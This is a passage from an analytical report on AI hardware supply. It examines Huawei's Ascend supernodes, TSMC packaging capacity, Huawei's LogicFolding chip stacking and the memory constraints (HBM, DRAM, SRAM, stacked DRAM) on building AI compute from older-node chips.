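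### What Huawei has delivered since

In September 2025, Huawei said it aimed to meet long-term demand with supernodes built from chips made on the process nodes practically available in mainland China. It announced systems with 8,192 and 15,488 processors. The systems it has delivered so far are much smaller.

| System | Processors | Peak 8-bit operations a second | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
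| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 0.6 million trillion | More than 1,000 supernodes deployed |
| Ascend 950 supernode | 1,024 | 1 million trillion | In commercial use |
| Atlas 950, 2025 plan | 8,192 | 8 million trillion | Planned for late 2026 |
| Ascend 960 supernode | 4,096 | 8 million trillion | Planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Atlas 960, 2025 plan | 15,488 | 30 million trillion | Planned for late 2027 |

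Converge Digest reported the 2025 plans. By September 2026, the largest supernode of the 950 generation had 1,024 processors, according to 董 and 白 (2026), in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*. The Ascend 960 supernode should match the computing power once planned for the Atlas 950 with half as many processors, but about a year later. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, mentions Atlas clusters of 15,488 chips, so Huawei may still intend to build the largest size.

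Sources disagree about which chip the 1,000 deployments use. TechNode says the 910C, while 董 says the newer 950. The 910C is more likely, because 杨's (2026) account of the keynote, *华为汪涛全联接大会2026演讲*, also names it. A thousand CloudMatrix systems would draw 0.56 gigawatts and match the peak 16-bit arithmetic of about 60,000 Rubin packages, which would draw a quarter of a gigawatt. For work that Rubin can do in 4 bits, the same systems would match only about 0.06 gigawatts of Rubin.

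Huawei has brought forward one version of its Ascend 960 processor by nine months, to early 2027, and another by three months. Supply is a bigger problem than design. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reported that Huawei planned to offer Ascend 950 computing abroad through its cloud service from 30 November. Three days after that report, Shilov wrote that Huawei was shelving its global chip rollout because Chinese demand exceeded supply.

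The 960 supernode will also connect its chips differently, with optical units a few centimetres from the processors, so electrical signals travel only a short distance before being converted to light. The 550 kW saving is about 134 W per processor. Huawei expects the supernode to be available 99.8% of the time.

Huawei's claims for larger supernodes are harder to accept. It says communication takes more than 40% of training time in clusters of conventional servers. It also says, based on its own simulation of a 100,000-chip cluster, that 4,096-chip supernodes would raise the useful share of peak arithmetic 2.75-fold compared with eight-chip servers. But eliminating a 40% loss raises output only 1.7-fold (1 ÷ 0.6). A 2.75-fold gain would require communication to take 64% of the time, or some other improvement.

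### Packaging capacity

Older chips need more packaging to deliver the same computing power, and packaging is already scarce. CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging process for AI processors, puts the processors and HBM on an interposer. The industry measures CoWoS capacity in interposer wafers.

TSMC should reach about 130,000 CoWoS wafers a month by the end of 2026 and plans to reach 260,000 by 2028, according to *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026). The bank Mizuho estimates 140,000 for 2026, according to *對手看不到車尾燈！外資瑞穗證券上修台積電先進製程與先進封裝產能* (TechNews, 2026). *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) cites market talk of at least 200,000 for 2027.

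Other customers have already claimed most of this packaging capacity. TSMC's chief executive called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that Nvidia and Apple dominate TSMC's advanced chip and packaging capacity, and that Amazon is taking more 3 nm wafers for its own chips. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share of CoWoS to rise in 2027 at Nvidia's expense (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

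The running example needs about 1.2 interposer wafers for each processor wafer. This assumes that 59% of the silicon on each 7 nm wafer works, as with the 200 mm² chiplets, and that the interposer has twice the area of the processor dies, to leave room for memory.

| Wafer supply in the running example | 7 nm-class wafers a year | Interposer wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| After one year, low | 0.5 million | 50,000 |
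| After one year, high | 3 million | 300,000 |
| After three years, low | 1.8 million | 180,000 |
| After three years, high | 9 million | 890,000 |

After one year, the high case needs more than all the CoWoS capacity expected in 2027. After three years, it needs more than three times the capacity TSMC plans for 2028.

Packaging lines can grow faster than fabs, though. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, while a new fab takes two to three years to build. Outside packaging companies are also expanding, and fan-out or silicon bridges would reduce the need for large interposers. A large increase in packaging capacity within three years is therefore plausible, but in the first year packaging could limit output as much as wafer supply does.

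A shortage of materials could slow this down even if companies build new packaging lines, because each package needs a substrate, a small, dense circuit board that connects it to the rest of the server. High-end substrates contain a special glass cloth that expands very little when heated, and most of it comes from one Japanese company, Nittobo.

### How much efficiency to expect

Patel's main objection to relying on packaging is that leading-edge chips can use it too, since almost anything that works at 7 nm will also work at 3 nm. Huawei went from one die per package to two because it couldn't shrink its transistors, but Nvidia has also moved to two, and Rubin Ultra should have four in 2027.

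This is a strong argument against expecting packaging to close the gap between nodes. Chiplets improve yield more on a process with many defects than on a clean one, but that only reduces a disadvantage that comes on top of the node gap. Older chips can also displace better ones when packaging lines are full. If a 7 nm package does a quarter of the work of a Rubin package of the same size, making it in place of the Rubin package loses four times as much computing as it adds, as long as Rubin dies are available. This objection is weaker once EUV limits the supply of Rubin dies, because new packaging lines could then add computing that would otherwise not exist.

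System efficiency in the running example could reasonably be 0.5 to 0.9 times Rubin's. The upper end assumes a network as good as CloudMatrix's, where hiding communication gained less than 10%. The lower end assumes conventional servers, which Huawei says lose more than 40% of training time to communication, plus a little more loss from the larger number of chips. Both ends are judgments, since nobody has compared a 7 nm supernode with Rubin.

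The range covers training, prefill and generating answers at moderate speed. For very fast answers, a system with links like Hopper's could fall to between 0.1 and 0.15, based on the extra factor of 7 to 10 in Patel's comparison.

The table applies the main range to a very good 7 nm chip with a quarter of Rubin's arithmetic per wafer. All figures are in Rubin-equivalent gigawatts a year.

| Wafer supply | Before communication losses | After communication losses |
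|---|---|---|
| After one year, low | 2 | 1–2 |
| After one year, high | 14 | 7–13 |
| After three years, low | 8 | 4–7 |
| After three years, high | 41 | 21–37 |

Power requirements don't fall with output, because chips draw power even while waiting for data. In the high case after three years, the 7 nm systems would still need about 160 gigawatts, four to eight times as much as Rubin would need for the same useful work.

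## Work out what stacking logic gains

Huawei's die-stacking method, LogicFolding, splits a single block of logic across two layers of silicon. The first product to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro phone processor, went on sale in September 2026. Huawei says the chip has 55% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor, without a new process node. But Huawei counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one, so the figure is a poor guide to how many wafers the chip needs.

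### How LogicFolding differs from other stacking

Most stacked chips join parts that would make sense as separate dies. AMD's V-Cache puts a cache memory die above or below a processor, and its MI350X puts compute dies on top of dies that hold cache and connections to the rest of the system. Ahmad and Wagner explain that LogicFolding instead splits a logic block across dies, so a signal can cross between layers mid-calculation.

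Stacking logic takes a very large number of tiny connections. The solder bumps in HBM stacks are too large and too far apart, so Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper pads on two wafers face to face without solder. Each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). At the pads' pitch of 1.5 micrometres, a die that size has room for about 54 million of them. TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) reports that the actual number is around 50 million, of which 10–15% carry signals.

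He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, describes the method in a paper from May 2026, *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*. She proposes measuring progress by τ (tau), the time that a transistor, circuit, chip or whole system takes to respond, instead of by transistor size. Her "τ scaling" rule is

**next τ = current τ ÷ α**

where α is about 1.3 a year for phones and up to 10 a year for AI systems. With a range that wide, the rule is more of a target than a law. Moore's law at least specified a rate.

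Dan Hutcheson of TechInsights wrote in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law* (2026) that there was little new in Huawei's approach. Nvidia and TSMC also pointed out that the industry has stacked chips for a decade, according to Caixin Global (2026). That is true of stacking in general, but splitting logic this finely is harder than adding cache. Huawei's version may well contain something new, since Qualcomm reportedly plans to license the patents (Downing, *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, 2026).

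### From shorter wires to lower power

A wire's resistance and capacitance both grow with its length, so the delay along a plain wire grows with the square of its length. Designers break up long wires with buffers, small amplifiers that take up space and power. Folding a block helps in several steps:

1. Parts that were far apart now sit above one another, so the wires between them are shorter. On one processor core, He Tingbo reports about 30% less wire and less than half as many buffers in the clock network.
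2. Shorter wires have less capacitance, so each signal moves less charge.
3. Signals arrive earlier, which leaves spare time in each clock cycle.
4. The designer can use the spare time to raise the clock speed, or to lower the voltage. Transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage, but the circuit still finishes on time.

Lowering the voltage saves the most energy, because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage.

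The bonds have their own resistance and capacitance, so folding a path is worthwhile only if the shorter wires save more time than the bonds add. He Tingbo writes that they already do in memory and in the slowest paths of phone chips, but that the result depends on the workload.

### Where the power savings come from

Huawei compared the new chip with its predecessor at equal performance. TrendForce reports the results from He Tingbo's September paper on heat, and TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* gives the voltages for the main processor cores. Squaring the voltages shows how much of each saving the change in voltage explains.

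| Part of the chip | Power saving | Voltage | Saving from voltage alone | Further saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor cores | 41% | 1.1 V to 0.9 V | 33% | 12% |
| AI unit | 66% | 0.85 V to 0.55 V | 58% | 19% |
| Graphics unit | 58% | – | – | – |

The further saving is a share of what remains after the voltage cut. It includes the effects of shorter wires and any other design changes.

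The AI unit's result is the most relevant to data centres, but much of it doesn't depend on stacking. The unit does the same 29 trillion operations a second at a 63% lower frequency, so it must do about 2.7 times as many operations in each cycle (1 ÷ 0.37). On any chip with silicon to spare, a designer can reduce power by adding arithmetic circuits and running them more slowly at a lower voltage. The graphics unit also has twice as many compute units as before, according to IT之家.

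In November, 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reported Huawei's numbers for the AI unit and the main cores as *efficiency gains* of 66% and 41%. A 66% gain in efficiency would cut power by only 40%, less than the lower voltage alone should save, so the September description is probably correct. The November figure for the graphics unit was 45%, not 58%, perhaps because Huawei used a different test.

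The main cores' top frequency rose by a modest 13%, to 3.1 GHz. He Tingbo also credits more than 5% of performance to a separate technique that adjusts the clock after manufacturing, which designers might be able to use without stacking.

### What the teardown found

The video channel Geekerwan had a lab cut open Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. The upper die holds most of the execution units and appears to use SMIC's N+3 process, according to Bùi in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The lower die holds cache, input-output circuits and clock generators, and appears to use the older N+2 process. Huawei and SMIC haven't confirmed either process.

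This makes the first product look more like V-Cache than the name LogicFolding suggests, but unlike in V-Cache, each major block spans both dies. In the fastest core, for example, the caches sit directly beneath the circuits that load and store data. He Tingbo acknowledges that Huawei folded only selected critical paths, and calls the design deliberately conservative.

The Kirin is therefore good evidence that Huawei can bond cache closely to logic. It is weaker evidence that Huawei can stack one layer of heavily used arithmetic circuits on another, which an AI processor would need to double its computing per package.

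### Count the silicon, not the package

Huawei's density rises from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, a factor of 1.54, which it rounds up to 1.55. Two layers share that increase, so each holds only 0.77 times as many transistors per square millimetre as the old chip. For the same number of transistors, the stacked chip needs

**2 ÷ 1.54 = 1.3 times as much silicon**

Some of the loss comes from the lower die's less dense process. About 80,000 vertical connections also run through that die, and the space around them takes up 8% of its usable area. Folding more of the design would help, but Epoch AI puts the limit for two layers at about 310 million, twice the old density. Even then, a wafer would hold no more transistors than before, so stacking can save package area and energy but not wafers, unless each transistor also does more work.

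The finished chip has two dies of about 121 mm² each, or 241 mm² in total. Ahmad and Wagner measured its single-die predecessor at about 140 mm². The new chip therefore uses 72% more silicon but, based on Huawei's density figures, has only about a third more transistors.

Other measurements of the Kirin point the same way:

- **Main cores:** At equal performance, each core takes up 62.5% of the area of the old one, according to TechSoda. Over two layers, that is 1.25 times the silicon. TechNode (2026) reports that peak single-core performance rose by 24%, which would only about make up for the extra silicon.
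- **AI unit:** Its power fell by 66% and its power per unit of area by 73%, so its area must have grown by about a quarter (0.34 ÷ 0.27). Over two layers, that is 2.5 times the silicon. Its peak computing rose 2.4-fold, so it does about as much per square millimetre of silicon as before.

These estimates assume that each unit fills both layers and that Huawei measured area from above.

Huawei's densities also need converting to be comparable with other companies' figures. Its formula counts two transistors in each area of one gate pitch by one row height, which gives 154 million per square millimetre for N+3. The usual measure, an average over common types of circuit, gives 113 million. At that ratio, the stacked chip's 238 million becomes about 175 million per square millimetre of package, or 88 million per square millimetre of silicon. Rubin's 3 nm process has 224 million in a single layer.

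AMD stacks chips too. Its MI450X puts a 2 nm die on a 3 nm die. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same way of counting to it and got 460 million for 2026, compared with 295 million for Huawei's 2031 target.

### Bonding can waste good dies

Huawei bonds whole wafers before cutting them into chips, so a good die may be bonded to a faulty one. The yield of each stack is the yield of one die times the yield of the other, the same as for one flat die with their combined area. Bonding whole wafers therefore loses the yield advantage of smaller dies. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about half of stacks made from two phone dies work, but only about 1% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies do. Stacks of two 200 mm² chiplets would yield 35%, compared with 59% for each chiplet alone.

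For the Kirin, the same defect rate gives 53% for the stack and 69% for the older flat chip. Counting the extra silicon as well, a given number of wafers would make fewer than half as many working chips. (The real defect rates are unknown, and N+2 may have fewer defects than N+3.)

He Tingbo reports a yield of "~100%" with redundancy, but this appears to be the yield of the vertical connections, and spare connections can't repair a defect in the logic. According to IT之家, one analyst thinks the overall packaging yield may still be low, since Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive phones.

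Manufacturers can avoid this by testing and cutting the dies first, then bonding only the good ones. Sources disagree about whether China can buy the machines needed for this. B.W. Yang, a Taiwanese professor quoted by TechSoda, says Huawei bonds whole wafers because the machines are under strict export controls. Epoch lists them as uncontrolled. Epoch's version seems more likely, because China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of these machines, rose from 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, although Besi also sells other equipment. Either way, placing single dies at a pitch of 1.5 micrometres is harder than aligning two wafers.

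Two wafers also differ more than two parts of the same wafer do, so the transistors in the two layers may switch at slightly different speeds. This makes it harder to keep both layers in time with the clock. He Tingbo lists this as an open problem, along with the lack of design software that can treat both layers as one chip.

### Heat in a data centre chip

Two stacked layers of logic give off their heat through roughly the area of one. Caixin Global attributes the failure of Lakefield, an earlier stacked Intel processor, to problems with heat and yield.

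Huawei's measurements partly address this concern. At equal performance, the Kirin's main cores use 41% less power in 37.5% less area, so the heat per square millimetre falls by about 6%. In the AI unit, it falls by 73%. But these results depend on using the spare time to lower the voltage. He Tingbo describes τ as "a time law, not a joule law", and warns that a system can become ten times faster while using ten times the power.

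An AI processor is a much harder case. Epoch estimates that a phone chip draws perhaps 10 W and an Ascend hundreds of watts. If a flat chip is already at its cooling limit, a second layer adds computing only to the extent that each operation uses less energy. A 19% energy saving from shorter wires would allow about 23% more computing in the same package. Gaining much more would require lowering the voltage and running more circuits slowly, which uses more wafers.

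### Stacking in the running example

Huawei doesn't plan to use LogicFolding in an AI chip until the Ascend 990, around 2030. Huawei's July update kept that date, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper*. Epoch's roadmap shows no folding in the 950, 960, 970 or 980. He Tingbo does mention earlier stacking with coarser connections, so Huawei may put cache or other dies under its processors before then. Nvidia should ship stacked logic on a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028, about two years before Huawei.

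The running example covers the three years from the end of 2026, so LogicFolding would arrive just too late. The table assumes that AGI brings it forward. The calculation starts from the highest count after three years, nine million 7 nm-class wafers, and a very good 7 nm design, then applies the Kirin's silicon and power figures. The results do not account for communication losses.

| Design | Silicon for the same work | Rubin-equivalent GW | GW of systems | Rubin-equivalent GW if whole wafers are bonded |
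|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 41 | 160 | – |
| Stacked, like the Kirin's main cores | 1.25 times | 33 | 77 | 19 |
| Stacked, like the Kirin's AI unit | 2.5 times | 16 | 22 | 10 |

The last column assumes 200 mm² dies. The power savings are probably overestimated, since many data centre chips already run at lower voltages than a phone core at 1.1 V.

Stacking reduces the total in every row. In this example wafers run out before power does, whereas stacking would be a good trade for a country with plenty of wafers and little electricity. It would also ease the shortage of interposers. If processors and memory each take up half of an interposer, halving the processor area saves a quarter of the interposer. However, the bonding needs new production lines.

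Stacking could still get more out of scarce 7 nm wafers if the lower die came from an older node. Suppose cache and input-output circuits take up a third of a 7 nm AI processor. Moving them to the lower die would leave room for 1.5 times as much arithmetic circuitry on each 7 nm wafer. By TSMC's density figures, the lower die would need slightly more area than the upper die at 16 nm and nearly three times the upper die's area at 28 nm, so the plentiful 28 nm wafers would be little use. The extra arithmetic would also have to stay within the chip's heat limit. This design wouldn't need LogicFolding, since AMD already puts cache and input-output circuits under its AI processors.

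More arithmetic per package also makes it harder to supply the chip with data. In today's AI processors, data from HBM enters through the edges of the die. A second layer of logic adds arithmetic but no edge length, so each millimetre of edge would have to carry more data.

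## Find the memory

The running example has so far covered only arithmetic, but the speed at which a language model generates text often depends on how fast the chips can read memory.

### The bandwidth ceiling

To produce one token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory and do about two operations with each. If it can do both at once, then

**time per token = the longer of (bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ arithmetic speed)**

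Suppose eight of Huawei's Ascend 950DT processors run DeepSeek-R1, whose parameters fill 671 GB, and serve 100 conversations at once. According to Epoch AI, each processor has 144 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second, and can perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

- Each token uses only some of the model's experts, but 100 conversations together use nearly all of them, so the chips read about 671 GB per step.
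- Their combined bandwidth is 32 terabytes a second, so reading takes 21 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic for all 100 tokens takes only one or two milliseconds.

| Change to the eight chips | Reading | Arithmetic | Tokens a second, per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 ms | 1–2 ms | 48 |
| Twice the arithmetic | 21 ms | 0.5–1 ms | 48 |
| Twice the bandwidth | 10.5 ms | 1–2 ms | 95 |

Extra silicon from older wafers would therefore add nothing here unless it came with more memory bandwidth.

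Serving more users at once makes better use of the chips' arithmetic capacity, because each reading of the parameters serves everyone. Arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters at one or two thousand conversations. But each conversation needs its own memory. With 2,000 conversations, the 480 GB left over would give each one only 0.24 GB, too little for a long document. Spreading the model over more chips helps. Each of the 160 processors in Huawei's CloudMatrix test had only about 4 GB of parameters to read per step, so most of the data it read belonged to the conversations.

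### Who makes the memory

Four companies make most of the world's DRAM. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) estimates their capacity at the end of 2026 and how much they will add in each of the next two years.

| Maker | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Added in 2027 | Added in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 720,000 | 50,000 | 110,000 |
| SK Hynix | 595,000 | 60,000 | 90,000 |
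| Micron | 385,000 | 90,000 | 115,000 |
| CXMT (China) | 350,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
| Total | 2,050,000 | 270,000 | 395,000 |

The total comes to 24.6 million wafers a year. Wang and colleagues expect supply to fall short of demand by a high single-digit percentage in 2026 and by about 10–15% in 2027, with shortages possibly lasting through 2028. CXMT's average selling price more than quadrupled over the three quarters to March 2026. All four companies had operating margins of 70% or more in the first quarter.

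Patel traces the shortage to 2023, when memory makers were losing money and stopped building fabs. Since new fabs take two years to build, he expects them to add no meaningful supply until late 2027 or 2028. CXMT may be quicker. Notebookcheck reports that the company builds cleanrooms in 12 months, about half the usual time, though it still has to fill them with machines.

HBM makes the shortage worse, because a wafer of HBM holds less than a third as many bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Its supply is also more concentrated. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

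### How much of it needs EUV

Memory depends less on EUV than logic does. Patel estimates that EUV makes up about 28% of the cost of a 3 nm logic wafer but a percentage in the teens for DRAM, though that share is rising.

DRAM makers name their recent generations 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c, from oldest to newest. Samsung and SK Hynix were using EUV by 1a. Micron made 1a and its version of 1b without it, and built its first HBM4, the type of memory in Rubin, on its 1b process. CXMT, which can't buy EUV machines, makes most of its DRAM on a process equivalent to 1z. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that CXMT announced mass production of its next generation in September 2026. Wang and colleagues consider that generation equivalent to 1a.

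The memory in the running example therefore doesn't have to use the 135 EUV machines calculated earlier. Making it without them would reduce density somewhat and require a lot of extra patterning, but Micron has shown that it can be done. One complication is the base die, the logic chip at the bottom of each HBM stack. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on a 4 nm-class process, according to SemiAnalysis' *ISSCC 2026*, and that process needs EUV.

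### Why Huawei runs out of memory before processors

China, for example, can make older-node processors but not enough HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026 and works out where the memory for each comes from.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower DRAM, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
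| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Only 16% of the processors use Chinese HBM. Epoch's model of the smuggling is speculative because it infers volumes from jumps in two distributors' revenue, but earlier estimates of the Chinese supply agree with it fairly well. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reported a SemiAnalysis projection that CXMT would make 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* estimated enough for 600,000 processors, but it assumed a 70% yield. At CXMT's apparent yield of about 25%, the same calculation gives about 220,000.

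SMIC could probably supply more dies than this. A wafer has room for about 120 dies of the size Huawei uses in the 950. At the 35% yield in Epoch's example, 42 would work, enough for 21 processors. Even if SMIC makes only 20,000 7 nm-class wafers a month and two-thirds of them go to phones, the rest would make 1.7 million processors a year, seven times as many as Chinese HBM can supply.

CXMT had begun producing small quantities of HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, by the end of August 2026, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. Two people told Reuters in October that 20–30% of the output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed closer to SK Hynix's older HBM3. Wang and colleagues had modelled a similar overall yield of about 25% for CXMT's HBM3, with 35% of dies passing testing and 70% of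 the stacks made from those dies working.

CXMT also has a financial reason to go slowly on HBM, since ordinary DRAM is much more profitable. Its share offering included no dedicated HBM project. Wang and colleagues nevertheless expect government pressure to raise its HBM capacity from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028. The Chinese flash maker YMTC plans to use half of a new plant for DRAM and is also moving into HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*.

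Huawei sells processors with HBM under its own brand, but it doesn't say who makes the memory. As of late November, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Reuters found that Huawei and three other Chinese firms had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

Epoch expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce the equivalent of about a million H100s a year by 2028. That is less than half a Rubin-equivalent gigawatt, if Rubin's 8-bit speed is half its 4-bit speed. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China starts processing 600,000 HBM wafers each month, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, or 5 to 8 Rubin-equivalent gigawatts.

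### Keep the model on the chip

One way to avoid HBM is to store the whole model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor itself. The American start-up Groq did this with its first chip, which GlobalFoundries made at 14 nm. The chip has no DRAM. Its 230 MB of SRAM can deliver 80 terabytes a second, nearly four times the bandwidth of a Rubin package.

The drawback is capacity. Groq used 576 chips to run Llama 2 70B, a model about a tenth the size of DeepSeek-R1. Each user got roughly 300 tokens a second, which was extremely fast in early 2024. DeepSeek-R1 would need more than 2,900 of these chips just to hold its parameters, which would fit in the HBM of five Ascend 950DTs.

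The silicon is cheap. About 70 of Groq's 725 mm² dies fit on a wafer, so 2,900 dies would take 42 wafers, ignoring defects. At the 2020 price of about $4,000 per 16 nm wafer, that comes to about $170,000. Complete cards cost far more. A distributor listed a card with one Groq chip for about $20,000, so 2,900 cards would cost about $58 million. At around 250 W each, they would draw about 0.7 megawatts, more than a whole CloudMatrix.

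SRAM also takes too many wafers for a large build-out. A million 14 nm wafers of Groq chips would hold about 16 million GB, and a million 28 nm wafers would hold even less. One gigawatt of Rubin has 256,000 packages with 288 GB of HBM each, or about 74 million GB in total.

Nvidia licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, for a reported $20 billion, and announced its own version in 2026. Each new chip has about 500 MB of SRAM and is made on a 4 nm-class process. A rack of 256 chips has 128 GB, less than half the HBM in one Rubin package. Nvidia therefore pairs these racks with Rubin systems, which store the conversation data and do part of the work on every token. This suggests that SRAM is worth paying for when users want very fast answers, but Nvidia doesn't treat it as a replacement for HBM, or 14 nm as good enough.

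### Bond DRAM onto older logic

Another option is to stack DRAM directly on the processor, so that data can pass through the whole face of the die and not only its edges. *A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) reports that DRAM joined to logic by hybrid bonding has 110,000 connections per square millimetre and uses 0.66–0.88 picojoules to read each bit, 77–83% less than HBM. For a chip that reads 4 terabytes a second, this would cut memory power from about 125 W to 25 W.

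This suits older nodes better than most ideas because even a slow processor can generate text well if its memory is very fast. The paper describes designs with logic at 40 and 28 nm. Capacity is also reasonable, since one layer over an 800 mm² die would hold about 20 GB at 0.2 gigabits per square millimetre, a density typical of 18 nm-class DRAM. DeepSeek-R1 would fit on 34 such chips. But the processor must stay fairly cool because DRAM loses its data faster when it is hot.

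The best-known proposal comes from Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor association. In November 2025, he said that 14 nm logic bonded to 18 nm DRAM, both made in China, could match Nvidia's 4 nm chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*, he claimed 120 trillion operations a second at about 60 W, or 2 trillion per watt, but didn't state the number format.

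Whether Wei's claim is plausible depends on that missing detail. Nvidia's B200 does about 8.3 trillion 4-bit operations per watt and 2.1 trillion 16-bit ones. If Wei meant 16-bit arithmetic, his chip would be as efficient as the B200, which is hard to believe because a 16 nm chip needs about three times as much power as a 5 nm one for the same work in TSMC's series. Lower-power memory access can't make up the difference, since HBM accounts for only about a fifth of the B200's power, even at full bandwidth. If he meant 4-bit arithmetic, the claim is quite plausible, but his chip would be only a quarter as efficient as the B200. Matching one B200's peak speed would take 21 of his chips if he meant 16-bit arithmetic and 83 if he meant 4-bit.

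In the speech, as translated in Geopolitechs' *Top Chinese chip expert*, Wei also said that a computing centre doing 10²¹ operations a second would use 85% less energy than one with a traditional architecture, at 57% of the cost. At 2 trillion operations per watt, the centre's chips would draw 500 megawatts. The traditional centre's would then draw 3.3 gigawatts and do only 0.3 trillion operations per watt. Nvidia's B200 does seven times as many per watt even at 16 bits, so Wei can't have been comparing his design with current Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware found no evidence that the chip exists.

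Simulations give a better idea of how such chips might behave. *Exploring the Efficiency of 3D-Stacked AI Chip Architecture for LLM Inference* (Liu, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator called VOXEL. Nobody sells a chip of this type, so the researchers checked VOXEL against one they emulated on a Graphcore processor, which has thousands of cores with their own memory. VOXEL's results came within 6.8% of the emulator's.

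They found that much of the extra bandwidth is easy to waste. A DRAM bank can read from only one row at a time, and switching rows takes time. In HBM, several banks share each connection, so another bank can send data during the switch. In a stacked chip, each bank has its own connection, which sits idle until the bank is ready. Adding bandwidth or cores can therefore bring little benefit. Placing the model's data to account for these delays removed up to 80.7% of the resulting overhead. How the work was divided among the cores changed performance by a factor of up to 1.84, and congestion between cores could slow the chip by a factor of 1.3.

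Stacked DRAM improved energy efficiency most during text generation. It helped much less during prefill, where an older node is weakest. With good software, stacking is probably the best use for 14 nm wafers, but the three-year example leaves little time to develop a chip, its software and a bonding line. For comparison, the Japanese firm SAIMEMORY and Intel plan to finish prototypes of a nine-layer DRAM stack by 2027 and start mass production in 2029, according to TrendForce.

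### Use ordinary DRAM or flash

Ordinary DRAM is the easiest substitute to buy, but Patel objects that it wastes the processor because it supplies data too slowly. An HBM4 stack takes up 11–13 mm of the chip's edge and delivers about 2.5 terabytes a second. DDR5, the standard memory for servers, would deliver 64–128 gigabytes a second through the same length of edge, 20 to 40 times less.

But an older chip has less computing power to leave idle when memory is slow. Huawei's 950PR has 1.6 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, probably from something like LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. The table compares arithmetic speed with memory bandwidth.

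| Chip | Trillion 4-bit operations a second | Terabytes a second | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 35,000 | 22 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2,000 | 1.6 | 1,250 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2,000 | 4 | 500 |

The 950PR has slightly more memory bandwidth relative to its computing speed than Rubin, even though it uses no HBM. Huawei still sells it mainly for prefill, because each chip reads memory slowly and a fast answer would require spreading the model across a large number of chips. A faster processor also needs more bandwidth to keep the same ratio. A B300 moved to 7 nm would do 8,700 trillion operations a second, so it would need 5.5 terabytes a second to match Rubin's ratio, and four stacks of HBM3E can't provide that much.

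Patel's interviewer suggested accepting slower answers from AI agents that work unattended. Patel guessed that Anthropic could cut the price of one of its models by a factor of four or five by running it at half speed, even with HBM, but said the company doesn't because nobody wants a slow model. This is good evidence about customers in 2026, but weaker evidence about what customers would accept if memory were so scarce that they could only get a slow AI worker or none.

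Flash is cheaper still and needs no EUV, but a fast solid-state drive reads only about 14 gigabytes a second, so reading DeepSeek-R1's parameters once would take 48 seconds. Stacked flash could be far quicker, and SanDisk is developing a version with bandwidth similar to HBM's. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it suits a model's fixed parameters better than the constantly changing data from conversations. Flash could reduce the need for DRAM but not remove it.

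### Memory for the running example

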